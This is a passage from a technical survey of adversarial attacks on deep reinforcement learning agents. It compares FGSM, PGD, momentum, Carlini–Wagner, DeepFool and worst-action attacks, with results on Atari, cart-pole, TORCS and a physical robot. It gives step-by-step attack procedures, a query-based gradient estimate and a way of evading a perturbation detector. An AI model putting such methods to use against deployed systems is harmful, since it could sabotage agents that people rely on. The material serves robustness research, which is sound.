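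Another remedy is to replace cross-entropy with the margin, which is the highest competing score minus the label's score. This loss contains no exponentials and leaves out all other scores. Croce and Hein tested one of the strongest standard attacks on 43 classifiers trained to resist attacks. It reduced average accuracy to 54.8 percent with cross-entropy and to 50.4 percent with the margin loss. *Theoretical Analysis of Relative Errors in Gradient Computations for Adversarial Attacks* (2025) warns that leaving out the other scores can also weaken an attack.

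When a gradient method fails, the policy may still be easy to fool. In *Reinforcement Learning Disrupts Gradient-Based Adversarial Optimization*, Zou, Singelée and colleagues (2026) trained image classifiers by rewarding correct guesses, much as one trains a policy. Against a multi-step gradient attack, one small network trained this way kept 56 percent accuracy, compared with 5 percent for the same network with ordinary training. The reward-trained network's gradients were small and changed direction erratically. But perturbations computed on an ordinarily trained network still fooled the reward-trained networks, so harmful perturbations existed even though the reward-trained networks' own gradients didn't lead to them.

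### Many small steps and momentum

Projected gradient descent (PGD) computes a new gradient before each of its small steps:

x_(k+1) = clip(x_k + α × sign(∇J(x_k)))

α is the step size, and the clip function moves any input that is more than ε from its original value back to that limit. In the curved example above, steps of 0.015 would take the input to δ = 0.075, where the margin is lowest and the action has changed. PGD also updates the weights on the competing actions, so one that has gained probability counts for more in the next gradient.

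PGD usually starts from a random point within the budget. In the driving example, even a slight push to one side breaks the tie between "left" and "right", and later steps increase the difference. *Geometry Is Not Robustness* (2026) repeats a common argument for PGD: runs from different starting points tend to reach similarly high losses, which suggests they come close to the worst perturbation that gradients can find.

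Momentum helps when the gradient keeps changing direction. The usual variant, MI-FGSM, keeps a running total

g_k = μ × g_(k−1) + ∇J(x_(k−1)) / ‖∇J(x_(k−1))‖₁

and steps along the sign of g_k. The factor μ sets how much the earlier gradients count. Korkmaz, in *Nesterov Momentum Adversarial Perturbations in the Deep Reinforcement Learning Domain* (2020), adapted a related method to policies. It computes the gradient a little way ahead, at the point to which the accumulated momentum would carry the input, as *Understanding and Diagnosing Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) explains. According to the survey *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Through Adversarial Attacks and Training* (2024), the method also carries momentum over from one moment of the game to the next.

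*ACADIA* (Ali, Al Ameedi et al., 2022) measured how often FGSM and a 20-step PGD changed the actions of DQN agents at ε = 8/255, or eight grey levels. It tested ordinary agents and agents trained with RADIAL, which penalises a network if small perturbations could change its outputs too much.

| Agent | Actions changed, FGSM | Actions changed, PGD | Return, FGSM | Return, PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
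| Pong, ordinary | 85% | 100% | −21 | −21 |
| BankHeist, ordinary | 100% | 100% | 0 | 6 |
| RoadRunner, ordinary | 79% | 99% | 100 | 200 |
| Pong, RADIAL | 28% | 99% | 20.7 | −20.9 |
| BankHeist, RADIAL | 47% | 99% | 0 | 2.3 |
| RoadRunner, RADIAL | 91% | 99% | 247 | 17 |

On ordinary agents, PGD changed more actions than FGSM in two of the three games but lowered the score no further, because FGSM alone reduced it almost to the minimum. On the RADIAL agent in Pong, PGD lowered the score from near-perfect to near the minimum, while FGSM had almost no effect. In BankHeist, the RADIAL agent scored zero under FGSM even though fewer than half of its actions changed.

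The random start seems to matter against agents trained to resist perturbations. MI-FGSM, which has momentum but no random start, changed 75 percent of the RADIAL agent's actions in Pong, while a version with a random start changed 99 percent. Because of its extra steps, PGD took 94 milliseconds to compute a perturbation in Pong on an ordinary processor, compared with 6 for FGSM. An agent that acts on every fourth frame of a game running at 60 frames per second has 67 milliseconds per decision, so PGD would have been too slow for live play on that machine.

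Momentum strengthens the attack modestly but consistently at much smaller perturbation budgets. *Who Is the Strongest Enemy?* (2021) tested the objective of Huang and colleagues with and without Korkmaz's momentum on DQN agents and on A2C agents, which are close relatives of A3C. It ran 1,000 episodes for each result. Adding momentum lowered the average return in 12 of 13 combinations of game and algorithm and left it unchanged in the other. In Pong, with ε = 0.0002, the score of a DQN that normally scored 21 fell to −10 without momentum and −14 with it. Many of the other differences were small compared with the variation between episodes.

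More gradient steps don't always do more harm. In *RoAd-RL*, Mohan, Kriegl and Schön (2026) attacked a DQN that lands a simulated spacecraft using eight input numbers. They averaged the return over budgets from 0 to 0.05 and divided it by the clean return. The result was 0.79 for FGSM and 0.85 for PGD, so FGSM's single step did more damage. They suggest that one step was already enough to cross the boundaries between actions. Their settings may also have weakened PGD, which took ten steps of ε/10. An input could reach the limit of the budget only if its slope kept the same sign at every step, whereas FGSM moves every input with a nonzero slope to the limit.

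In the same study, FGSM improved the play of a poorly trained PPO agent, whose preferred actions were often bad. Its average return rose to 1.28 times the clean value.

Duan, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Adversarial Attacks in Reinforcement Learning from Policy Distribution Perspective*, also found FGSM more harmful than 50-step PGD in three navigation tasks with continuous actions. For PGD, they computed each gradient from randomly sampled actions, a method they argue captures only part of how the policy responds.

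### What the attacks do to Atari scores

Huang and colleagues were the first to attack trained policies in this way. They tested the attack on the Atari games Chopper Command, Pong, Seaquest and Space Invaders. They trained agents for each game with DQN, A3C and trust region policy optimization (TRPO), which limits how much the policy may change in each update. For each pair of game and algorithm, they trained five policies from different random starting weights and kept up to three of the best. They averaged each reported return over ten episodes.

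In many cases, l-infinity FGSM with ε = 0.001 reduced the return by half or more. All three algorithms were vulnerable, but DQN was the most susceptible, especially to the l-infinity version in Pong, Seaquest and Space Invaders. The experiment doesn't show why, but one possible reason is that Q-values in Atari games often lie close together. A small shift is then enough to make a DQN switch actions completely, while an agent that samples its actions only changes their probabilities. Each result comes from only ten episodes. Huang and colleagues also reported returns, not how often each action occurred, so their results don't show whether the agents switched to the second-best action or a worse one.

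They also computed perturbations on one network and applied them to another. The perturbations did less damage than on the original network if the second network was trained with the same algorithm from different starting weights, and less still if it was trained with a different algorithm. In most games, the perturbations still reduced the return considerably, especially at larger ε. The l1 version lost very little of its effect even between algorithms. The survey *Enhancing Security in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports similar results from strategy games, where perturbations designed for DQN agents remained effective against A2C and PPO agents.

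An FGSM step computed from one network's gradient can lower another network's margin even if the two gradients are not very similar. If the signs of their slopes agree on a share q of the pixels, and agreement is as common where slopes are steep as elsewhere, the borrowed step lowers the margin by 2q − 1 times as much as a step computed from the second network's own gradient. With agreement on 55 percent of pixels, the borrowed step has 10 percent of the full effect, while random noise of the same size typically has less than 1 percent.

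More recent results show that an ordinary DQN can withstand little perturbation. *Towards Optimal Adversarial Robust Reinforcement Learning with Infinity Measurement Error* (2025) compares a 10-step PGD with MinBest, its name for the attack of Huang and colleagues. The table gives average returns over 50 episodes for an ordinary DQN and for CAR-DQN, an agent trained on the most harmful perturbations PGD could find while changing each pixel by at most 1/255, or one grey level.

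| Game | Ordinary DQN, clean | MinBest, 1/255 | PGD, 1/255 | CAR-DQN, clean | MinBest, 5/255 | PGD, 5/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 21.0 | −21.0 | −21.0 | 21.0 | −0.8 | −21.0 |
| Freeway | 33.9 | 0 | 0 | 34.0 | 26.2 | 3.8 |
| BankHeist | 1,317 | 0 | 22 | 1,307 | 819 | 83 |
| RoadRunner | 41,492 | 0 | 0 | 49,700 | 23,218 | 2,574 |

Perturbations of one grey level are enough for either PGD or MinBest to ruin the ordinary DQN's performance, so the choice of attack hardly matters at that size. CAR-DQN lost at most 13 percent of its return under the same perturbations. At five grey levels, PGD did far more damage to CAR-DQN than MinBest did in every game, so testing with MinBest alone would have made the agent look much more robust than it was.

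However, MinBest can be a stronger attack than PGD on agents trained to resist perturbations. Against a RADIAL agent at the same budget, MinBest reduced the Pong score from 21 to 4.9, while PGD left it at 21. In BankHeist, a RADIAL agent scored 733 under MinBest and 1,093 under PGD.

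## How the Carlini–Wagner method finds the smallest change that alters the action

The Carlini–Wagner method searches for the smallest perturbation that changes the policy's action, whereas FGSM takes one step of a fixed size to push the policy as far from its best action as that step allows. The search takes thousands of gradient computations. Because it stops as soon as another action scores highest, the new action is usually one the policy had scored almost as high as the original, and rarely the worst one.

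### The objective

Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, designed the method for image classifiers and used it to reach chosen labels. Chen, Sharma and colleagues (2017), in *EAD*, give the non-targeted version of the loss. For a policy with scores z (the Q-values, in a DQN), the method looks for the perturbation δ that minimises

‖δ‖₂² + c × f(x + δ)

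f(x′) = max(z_a*(x′) − highest competing score at x′, −κ)

The first term is the squared length of the perturbation. The second contains the margin between the original best action and its strongest competitor. This margin is positive while the original action ranks highest, zero at a tie, and negative once a competitor leads. The confidence parameter κ, usually set to 0, is the lead at which f stops falling. Once a competitor leads by κ, only a shorter perturbation improves the objective.

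The constant c weights the margin term against the squared distance. Suppose the scores are linear and there is one competing action, with margin M and a margin gradient of length g. Moving a distance t towards the boundary gives an objective of t² + c(M − gt), which is lowest at t = cg/2. The boundary lies at t = M/g, so the search reaches it only if c is at least 2M/g². With a smaller c, the search stops before the boundary and the action stays the same.

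Every larger c gives the same answer in a linear model, but in a real network a large c makes the first steps depend almost entirely on f, which can make the perturbation longer than necessary. Carlini and Wagner therefore look for the smallest c that works. In 70 percent of cases, the resulting perturbation was within 5 percent of the best length for any c, and in 98 percent of cases it was within 30 percent.

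Carlini and Wagner also compared seven versions of the loss f on 1,000 attacks against a classifier of handwritten digits. Cross-entropy, the usual choice until then, did worst, with perturbations three times as long as those from the best version. Its slope averaged about 2⁻²⁰ near the original image and 2⁻¹ at the closest adversarial one, so a weight c large enough to start the search was about half a million times too large by the end. The classifier's scores changed almost linearly between the two images, so a loss based on the margin between scores can use one value of c throughout.

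### The search, step by step

1. Choose a small starting value of c, such as 0.001.
2. Write each pixel as ½(tanh(w) + 1). This always lies between 0 and 1, so the optimiser can change w freely without producing an impossible pixel.
3. Compute the gradient of the whole objective with respect to w and take a small step that lowers the objective. Repeat this many times, keeping the shortest perturbation that changes the action.
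4. If any perturbation changed the action, try a smaller c. Otherwise, try a larger one.
5. After a fixed number of rounds, return the shortest successful perturbation from all of them.

Carlini and Wagner ran 20 rounds of 10,000 steps, or 200,000 gradient computations per image, while Chen and colleagues ran 9 rounds of 1,000 steps. Carlini and Wagner's optimiser came within 5 percent of its final result in the first 1,000 steps in 92 percent of cases, so the shorter version probably loses little.

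The search can still fail. The software described in *Adversarial Robustness Toolbox v1.0.0* (2018) stops searching if c exceeds an upper limit. Gradient descent can also stop at a perturbation that no small adjustment improves, even though a smaller one exists. Carlini and Wagner reduce this risk by restarting from several random points near the original image.

### Which action the policy switches to

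An example with two inputs and four actions shows where the search ends. Each action's score is linear in the inputs, so the distance to the boundary where another action's score equals the best action's is the margin between the two scores divided by the length of the difference between their gradients.

| Action | Score | Gradient of the score | Margin | Length of the margin's gradient | Distance to the boundary |
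|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best | 2.0 | (1, 2) | – | – | – |
| Runner-up | 1.9 | (4, 6) | 0.1 | 5 | 0.02 |
| Third | 1.4 | (−2, 2) | 0.6 | 3 | 0.20 |
| Worst | 0.5 | (7, −6) | 1.5 | 10 | 0.15 |

The worst action's boundary is closer than the third action's because the worst action's score is much more sensitive to the inputs, but the runner-up's boundary is far closer than both. The shortest perturbation that reaches it is (0.012, 0.016), which gives the best action and the runner-up the same score, 2.044. A slightly longer perturbation makes a DQN switch to the runner-up. The smallest c that works is 2 × 0.1/25, or 0.008.

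For an agent that samples its actions from a softmax with T = 1, almost nothing changes at that point:

| Action | Original probability | κ = 0 (length 0.02) | κ = 0.9 (length 0.20) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best | 37.4% | 36.5% | 25.2% |
| Runner-up | 33.8% | 36.5% | 62.0% |
| Third | 20.5% | 19.3% | 9.6% |
| Worst | 8.3% | 7.7% | 3.2% |

With κ = 0, the best action always ends up about level with one competitor, so its probability is at most about 50 percent. This is a large change if the action started at 95 percent, but a very small one if the policy was already undecided. Raising κ to 0.9 makes the perturbation ten times as long and gives the runner-up a clear lead. The worst action becomes even less likely, although a perturbation of length 0.15 in another direction would have made it the top choice.

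A change made with κ = 0 is also fragile. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) warns that a slight further perturbation may restore the original decision. If the boundary is flat and the input lies almost on it, about half of all random noise draws will restore it. Perturbations made with κ = 0 also transfer poorly to other networks. When Chen and colleagues computed targeted perturbations on one digit classifier and applied them to another, few succeeded at κ = 0, but nearly 88 percent did at κ = 40. Values of κ don't carry over from one game to another, because Q-values have no fixed scale.

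In image classifiers, the nearest boundary can be much closer than the one for the least likely class. On a network that sorts photographs into 1,000 classes, Carlini and Wagner needed changes with an average l2 length of 0.32 to reach any other label and 2.22 to reach the least likely one. The ratio between these lengths may be smaller for an Atari policy, which has at most 18 actions.

Switching the agent to an action it rates almost as highly as its first choice may barely reduce its reward. *A Novel Bifurcation Method for Observation Perturbation Attacks on Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2024) describes a PPO agent with 20 actions that manages a building's energy storage. Non-targeted gradient attacks (not Carlini–Wagner) changed about 99 percent of the agent's actions without much effect on the building's power consumption. Lin and colleagues instead targeted the agent's least-preferred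 action, to reduce its reward as much as possible.

The non-targeted search doesn't always find the nearest boundary. The loss f includes only the highest-scoring competitor, so the first steps move toward the runner-up's boundary even if another action's boundary is closer. In an earlier example, the runner-up's boundary was 0.04 away and a third action's was only 0.025 away. If the two margin gradients are at right angles, the search reaches the runner-up's boundary and returns a perturbation 60 percent longer than necessary. Carlini and Wagner therefore describe the non-targeted attack as a faster but often less accurate substitute for running a targeted search for every label and keeping the smallest perturbation. For an Atari policy, the targeted approach would take up to 17 searches per state.

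DeepFool, an older method, deals with this directly. At each step it treats the scores as linear, computes the distance to every boundary, and moves to the nearest one. Tekgul and Marchal (2021), in *Real-time Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies*, write this step for a DQN as

Δ = (Q_a* − Q_b) / ‖∇Q_b − ∇Q_a*‖₂² × (∇Q_b − ∇Q_a*)

where b is the action with the nearest boundary. The length of Δ is the margin divided by the gradient length, as in the example. DeepFool needs few steps, but it also stops at the first changed decision without shortening the result. On the photographs, its perturbations had an average length of 0.91, almost three times that of the Carlini–Wagner ones.

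### Sparser changes and changes of a fixed length

The Carlini–Wagner method typically changes most pixels a little. Chen and colleagues' elastic-net attack concentrates the change on fewer pixels by adding the l1 norm to the objective:

‖δ‖₂² + β‖δ‖₁ + c × f(x + δ)

After each gradient step, the algorithm resets every pixel that is within β of its original value and moves all other pixels back towards their original values by β. When β = 0, the objective is the same as the Carlini–Wagner objective.

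Korkmaz used the elastic-net attack on Atari policies and described its perturbations as sparser but similar in l2 length. Chen and colleagues' measurements only partly support this. With β = 0.001 and randomly chosen target labels, the l1 norm on large photographs fell from 232 to 69, but the l2 length rose from 0.71 to 1.56. On handwritten digits, the l1 norm fell from 22.5 to 17.4 and the l2 length hardly changed.

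Minimal perturbations have a different length in every state, which makes them awkward to compare with random noise. In the same work, Korkmaz keeps only the direction of the minimal perturbation v and gives it a fixed length L:

s* = s + L × v / ‖v‖₂

Korkmaz chooses L so that noise of that length has little effect on the return. Any large effect of the rescaled perturbation must then come from its direction.

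The rescaled perturbation is no longer minimal. In the linear model, noise must be about 72 times the minimal length to change an Atari agent's action in just 1 percent of draws, so L could be dozens of times the length of v. At that distance, the new action may score well above the original, or the perturbation may have crossed another boundary, so the policy chooses a third action.

### Size, reliability and computing time compared with FGSM

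With normally distributed weights, the smallest FGSM step that works is only 1.25 times as long as the shortest perturbation. The difference grows when few pixels matter. If 100 pixels have equal weights and all the others have tiny, nonzero weights, FGSM still changes every pixel, and its step is about 17 times as long as the shortest perturbation.

FGSM makes the smaller perturbation when size is measured by the largest change to any pixel. With normally distributed weights, the most altered pixel in the shortest l2 perturbation changes more than three times as much as any pixel under FGSM. Chen and colleagues saw a similar pattern on small colour photographs with a ten-step version of FGSM. Its perturbations had an l2 length of 0.68, compared with 0.39 for Carlini–Wagner, but their largest change was 0.018, compared with 0.044.

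Carlini and Wagner also built an l-infinity version of their method, which penalises only changes above a threshold and gradually lowers that threshold. They compared it with FGSM on 1,000 photographs. For each photograph, they searched for the smallest ε at which FGSM succeeded. The sizes are averages over successful attacks:

| Goal | FGSM, size | FGSM, success | Carlini–Wagner, size | Carlini–Wagner, success |
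|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any other label | 0.004 | 100% | 0.004 | 100% |
| A random label | 0.064 | 2% | 0.006 | 100% |
| The least likely label | – | 0% | 0.010 | 100% |

FGSM did as well as the Carlini–Wagner method, which needs far more computation, when the attack only had to change the decision. Its single step almost always failed when the attack had to reach a particular label. On digits and small photographs, FGSM needed changes about 1.6 to 1.7 times as large even for the easiest target label. Experiments on policies usually apply FGSM with the same ε in every state, so the step is too small to change the action in some states and larger than necessary in others.

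The Carlini–Wagner method also works where vanishing gradients make FGSM fail. Carlini and Wagner showed this on networks trained by defensive distillation, which made the scores roughly 100 times larger. FGSM failed on these networks, but the margin loss found a perturbation for every image. In *Investigating Vulnerabilities of Deep Neural Policies* (Korkmaz, 2021), the method changed the actions of Atari agents using perturbations of at most 1/255 per pixel, even though the agents had been trained to withstand perturbations of that size.

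Rounding pixels to whole values can easily erase a minimal perturbation. On Carlini and Wagner's photographs, a perturbation of length 0.32, spread evenly, changes each colour value by only about a sixth of a grey level, so they search for nearby whole values when rounding undoes the change. An experimenter who perturbs an Atari screen must do the same, unless they add the perturbation after the pixels have been converted to decimal numbers.

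The method's main drawback is that it is slow. Carlini and Wagner report that their l2 and l-infinity attacks are typically 10 to 100 times slower than earlier ones. Huang and colleagues chose FGSM for their policies because it requires little computation, and accepted a somewhat lower success rate. Tekgul and Marchal measured an average of 1.8 milliseconds per state for FGSM-type attacks. At that rate, computing 9,000 gradients one after another for each state would take about 16 seconds, and computing 200,000 would take 6 minutes, so perturbing an episode of 1,000 steps would take between 4.5 and 100 hours. Running many states in parallel or stopping early reduces this considerably.

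Tekgul and Marchal conclude that attacks which solve an optimisation problem for each state are too slow for live play. They instead used DeepFool to build a single perturbation in advance and apply it to every state. Adding it takes 0.027 milliseconds, and it could remove an Atari agent's entire return while changing each pixel by at most 0.01.

Few studies have run FGSM and Carlini–Wagner on the same reinforcement learning agents. The 2026 benchmark by Mohan and colleagues includes FGSM, PGD and an attack on a few selected inputs, but not Carlini–Wagner. Li, Pan and Cambria (2022), in *Deep-Attack over the Deep Reinforcement Learning*, tested FGSM, PGD and Carlini–Wagner on DQN agents in five Atari games, averaging three runs per result. Their combined score is the average of two numbers: the normalised loss of return, and the share of attacks that changed the action minus the share of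 steps attacked. A higher score means a better attack. The table shows this score for attacks spread uniformly over the episode, and the returns of agents given extra training on PGD perturbations.

| Game | Score, FGSM | Score, PGD | Score, C–W | Return, clean | Return, FGSM | Return, PGD | Return, C–W |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 0.77 | 0.81 | 0.04 | 19.9 | 18.6 | 19.9 | 19.2 |
| Fishing Derby | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.54 | 31.3 | 27.2 | 30.1 | 10.3 |
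| Boxing | 0.66 | 0.70 | 0.37 | 74.7 | 40.7 | 58.6 | 36.3 |
| Seaquest | 0.67 | 0.64 | 0.54 | 1,400 | 980 | 1,080 | 950 |
| Ms. Pac-Man | 0.64 | 0.67 | 0.56 | 1,020 | 587 | 660 | 464 |

Carlini–Wagner had the lowest score in every game, took the longest, and changed the frames the least. Li and colleagues suggest that such small changes made it hard for their attacking agent to learn when to attack, but that can't explain these scores, because uniform attacks involve no learning.

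The Pong result suggests a simpler cause, which is that the Carlini–Wagner search often failed to change the action. FGSM's score of 0.77 is possible only if it attacked at most about 46 percent of steps. If Carlini–Wagner attacked equally often, its score of 0.04 means it changed the action in at most about half of its attempts. A search that works properly should nearly always succeed on an ordinary DQN, so these runs may have used too few optimisation steps or lost part of the perturbation to rounding. Against the agents with extra training, Carlini–Wagner reduced the return more than FGSM did in four of the five games. These results don't establish which method does more harm.

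Korkmaz and Brown-Cohen (2023), in *Detecting Adversarial Directions in Deep Reinforcement Learning to Make Robust Decisions*, compared how easily detectors could spot FGSM and Carlini–Wagner perturbations against the same agents in seven Atari games. They set each detector to raise a false alarm in 1 percent of clean states. A detector that measures how random noise shifts the probabilities of the actions caught 26 to 91 percent of FGSM perturbations, depending on the game, but only 0.4 to 12 percent of Carlini–Wagner ones. Their own detector, which measures the curvature of the loss, caught at least 99 percent of FGSM perturbations and 71 to 99 percent of Carlini–Wagner ones. They then altered the Carlini–Wagner objective to evade this detector, using up to 30,000 steps per search. Detection fell to between 38 and 85 percent, but the harder the perturbations were to detect, the less often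 they changed the agent's action.

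## Perturbations that aim at the worst action

A perturbation aimed at the worst action doesn't always do more harm than one that pushes the policy away from its best action. The worst action is usually the hardest to reach, so a small perturbation aimed at it may leave the agent's behavior unchanged. Even an agent that takes the worst action at every step may not get the lowest return, because an action that looks bad now can help it avoid larger losses later.

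### A loss for the worst action

Pattanaik and colleagues define an adversarial attack as any perturbation that makes the agent more likely to take the worst action. By this definition, an FGSM step that moves probability from the best action to the second-best action is not an attack. The definition depends on Q-values, so it applies only to agents with a value function. The trained Q-values must also be close to correct, since otherwise the "worst" action may be harmless.

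FGSM normally raises the loss −log π(a* | x). Pattanaik and colleagues instead lower the loss

J_w(x) = −log π(a_w | x)

This loss is the cross-entropy between the policy and a distribution that puts all its probability on the worst action. They prove that it fits the definition by noting that a logarithm rises whenever its argument rises, so the observation that minimises −log π(a_w) also maximises π(a_w).

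The proof is correct, but it covers only the exact minimiser among all allowed observations, which a gradient step rarely reaches. A very small step raises π(a_w) as long as the gradient isn't zero, but a larger one can overshoot, as FGSM can.

Raising π(a_w) also doesn't require lowering π(a*). By the same calculation as for FGSM, the direction that lowers the new loss fastest is

−∇J_w = ∇z_w − Σ π(b)∇z_b

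where z_b is the score of action b. A small step in this direction raises the worst action's score relative to the probability-weighted average of all the scores. In the earlier example with one input, the scores of the best action, the runner-up and the worst action had slopes of −3, +3 and −2. The weighted average slope is about −0.35, so the step lowers the input. Lowering it by 0.1 gives:

| Action | Score before | Score after | Probability before | Probability after |
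|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best | 2.0 | 2.3 | 53.5% | 66.9% |
| Runner-up | 1.8 | 1.5 | 43.8% | 30.1% |
| Worst | −1.0 | −0.8 | 2.7% | 3.0% |

This perturbation meets the definition of an attack, because it raises the worst action's probability from 2.7 to 3.0 percent. But the best action's probability rises far more. If the original scores are the true Q-values, an agent that samples its actions now plays slightly better, with an average Q-value of 1.85 instead of 1.83. A DQN takes the same action as before, and that action's score now leads by a wider margin. In this example, no change to the input can make the worst action rank first, because the best action still scores higher than it when the input falls, and the runner-up scores higher than it when the input rises.

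A deterministic agent takes the worst action only if that action outscores all the others. With four actions, its softmax probability must exceed 25 percent, so a perturbation that raises it from 3 to 20 percent does not make a DQN choose it. Reaching the worst action can also take a much larger perturbation than reaching the runner-up. With the Q-values used earlier (2.00, 1.98, 1.95 and 1.90) and equally sensitive margins, the perturbation must be at least five times as large.

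### Testing many candidates

Pattanaik and colleagues' strongest attacks don't rely on a single step. They generate many perturbed observations and check which action each one produces. The simplest version works as follows:

1. Draw uniform noise between −0.5 and 0.5 for each input, multiply it by ε and add it to the observation.
2. Compute the action that the policy takes on the noisy observation.
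3. Look up that action's Q-value in the true state.
4. Repeat this many times and keep the draw whose action has the lowest Q-value.

The second attack computes the gradient of −log π(a_w), scales it to an l2 length of 1, and tries steps of random length in the opposite direction. Trying several lengths guards against overshooting. The attack selects among the results by the same rule. The third attack takes the same number of gradient steps one after another and uses the observation it ends on, without checking the actions along the way.

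The selection rule can find a harmful perturbation that the loss alone would miss. Suppose no candidate makes the policy take the worst action, but one makes it take the third-best of four actions. The rule keeps that candidate because its action has the lowest Q-value found so far. The loss depends only on the worst action's probability, so selecting by loss alone may favour a candidate that leaves the agent's choice unchanged.

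### Results on cart-pole and mountain car

Pattanaik and colleagues tested these attacks on double deep Q-networks (DDQN), a variant of DQN that uses a second network to avoid overestimating Q-values. In cart-pole, the agent balances a pole on a moving cart and observes four numbers: the cart's position and speed, and the pole's angle and rate of rotation. In mountain car, a weak car must rock back and forth to climb a hill, and the agent observes only its position and speed.

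The sampled gradient steps reduced the reward most, followed by selected noise. Plain FGSM and the gradient descent attack reduced it less. Pattanaik and colleagues present this as evidence for their loss function, but that can't explain the cart-pole result. In the standard version of cart-pole, the agent can only push left or right. With two actions, lowering the probability of one raises that of the other by the same amount, so the old and new losses give the same perturbation direction. The advantage over FGSM must come from how the attack uses the gradient, most likely from trying many step lengths and keeping the most harmful result.

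The results of the gradient descent attack support this explanation. The attack used the new loss and took as many steps as the other attacks took samples, but it did less damage than random noise with selection. The new loss could have made a difference in mountain car, where the agent has a third action, letting the car roll, but the experiment doesn't separate the effect of the loss from that of selection.

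Selected noise can beat FGSM in these tasks because the observations have so few inputs. With two inputs, 100 uniform draws cover the allowed observations at a spacing of roughly a tenth of their range. The attack also queries the Q-function to check whether each draw worked, while FGSM tries one point and never checks it. A single draw of noise on an Atari screen has neither advantage, so the cart-pole and mountain car results are not evidence of how such noise affects a policy.

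Pattanaik and colleagues also attacked agents that compute Q-values from radial basis functions, which are smooth bumps centred on points spread across the observation space. These agents resisted the attacks better than the deep networks. Pattanaik and colleagues suggest that the output of a deep network, which consists of many linear pieces, can change abruptly between nearby observations, while the bumps interpolate smoothly. If so, the margins of the radial-basis agents have smaller gradients, and the boundaries between actions lie farther from the observations. They did not measure gradients or margins, so this explanation remains a guess.

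### Choosing when to attack

Lin and colleagues aimed the Carlini–Wagner method at the least preferred action, but only at moments when the choice of action seemed to matter. They measured this by the difference between the highest and lowest action probabilities:

c(s) = max π(a | s) − min π(a | s)

The attack perturbs the observation only when c(s) reaches a chosen threshold. For a DQN, the action probabilities come from a softmax with a temperature of 1. Lin and colleagues stopped the search for each perturbation once its largest pixel change fell below 0.007, or about 1.8 grey levels.

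The experiment used DQN and A3C agents on five Atari games. On average, attacking 25 percent of the steps reduced the reward as much as attacking all of them. This fits the idea that a wrong action does little harm when the Q-values are close together. However, the steps where a wrong action does the most harm also have the largest margin between the best and worst actions, so they tend to require the largest perturbations. Because the experiment varied how often the attack was applied but not which action it aimed at, it doesn't show whether the least preferred action did more harm than another wrong action would have.

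### Estimating the gradient from queries

An attacker can aim at the worst action without access to the network's weights. *Characterizing Attacks on Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Pan, Xiao and colleagues, 2022) estimated the gradient by raising and lowering each pixel slightly and recording how the loss changed. The loss was the cross-entropy with the lowest-Q action as the target. This takes two queries per pixel, or 14,112 for an image of 84 by 84 pixels.

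To save queries, they also tried an adaptive version that starts with randomly chosen pixels and then tests the neighbours of those where the loss is steepest. The table shows the reward of a DQN agent over the first 500 frames of TORCS, a car-racing simulator, with ε = 0.05:

| Perturbation | Queries per image | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 571 |
| FGSM with the network's own gradient | – | 6 |
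| All pixels tested | 14,112 | 12 |
| Adaptive, 40 rounds | about 3,500 | 43 |
| Adaptive, 20 rounds | about 2,000 | 90 |
| Adaptive, 10 rounds | about 1,200 | 221 |

A fixed random perturbation did no harm, with rewards between 582 and 604 at budgets of 0.05 and 0.10.

Testing pixels one by one uses queries far more efficiently than picking the best of many random draws. In the linear model with normally distributed weights, the best of 14,112 draws of sign noise on an image of this size lowers a margin only about 6 percent as much as a gradient step does. The same number of queries, used to test individual pixels, recovers nearly the whole gradient.

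The query-based attack, which aimed at the worst action, was not visibly more effective than FGSM, which only pushed the policy away from its best action. At ε = 0.005, FGSM reduced the Pong score from 6 to −14 and the query-based attack reduced it to −13. In Enduro, both reduced the score from 43 to 2. These scores may be too close to the minimum to show a difference.

Pan and colleagues also computed a single perturbation from a few early frames and applied it unchanged to all later ones. The reward in TORCS fell to 30 when they used the 20% of the first 60 frames in which the Q-values varied most between actions, but only to 303 when they used the 20% in which the Q-values varied least. The spread of the Q-values therefore helps in choosing which frames to compute a perturbation from, as well as when to apply one.

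In a physical test, a printed image patch designed to make the policy choose the worst action was placed in front of a small wheeled robot. A patch computed by querying the network succeeded at 50 percent of viewing angles, and one computed from the network's gradient succeeded at 55 percent.

### Why the worst action now may not give the worst return

Lin and colleagues also designed an "enchanting attack", which tries to steer an agent to a chosen game state over many steps. It uses a video prediction model to plan a sequence of actions that leads to that state. At every step, it runs the Carlini–Wagner method to induce the first planned action, and then plans again. The attack succeeded more than 70 percent of the time in three of the five games when the chosen state was fewer than 40 steps away. It did worse in Seaquest and Chopper Command, where randomly appearing enemies made the future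 harder to predict.

Pattanaik and colleagues considered such planning unnecessary because a trained agent's value function already contains information about the worst sequence of actions. But a Q-value is the return expected if the agent plays normally after the current action, so it doesn't account for later attacks.

*Who Is the Strongest Enemy?* constructs small decision problems in which this omission misleads the attacker. One of them has the following structure, with simple numbers added here. An agent first goes left or right, and then makes a second choice:

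| First action | Reward after the better second action | Reward after the worse second action |
|---|---|---|
| Left | 10 | 0 |
| Right | 8 | 7 |

Without an attack, the agent goes left and earns 10. The Q-values of the first step are 10 for left and 8 for right, so right counts as the worst action. An attacker who forces the worst action at both steps sends the agent right and leaves it with 7, whereas changing only the second action would leave it with 0. Minimising the probability of the best action also sends the agent right at the first step, because there are only two actions.

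The Q-value of 10 for going left is correct only if nobody interferes with the second choice. Under a continuing attack, left is the worse choice, worth 0 compared with 7 for right. A lemma in *Supplementary for Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning with Adversarial Attacks* relies on the same assumption. In the lemma, the optimal attacker minimises the current reward plus the discounted value V* of the next state. If V* is, as usual, the value of optimal play without interference, the formula describes the best single attack rather than the best continuing one.

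An attacker can still treat each state separately, provided it accounts for later attacks. *On the Tension Between Optimality and Adversarial Robustness in Policy Optimization* (2025) derives a gradient for improving an attacker. The gradient splits into a separate part for each state, and each part depends on how often the agent visits that state while under attack, so the attacker has to collect its data while attacking the agent.

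### Four objectives and a learned attacker

*Who Is the Strongest Enemy?* sorts attacks that treat each step separately into four types:

| Type | Goal at each step |
|---|---|
| MinBest | Minimise the probability of the best action |
| MaxWorst | Maximise the probability of the worst action |
| MinQ | Minimise the average Q-value of the actions taken |
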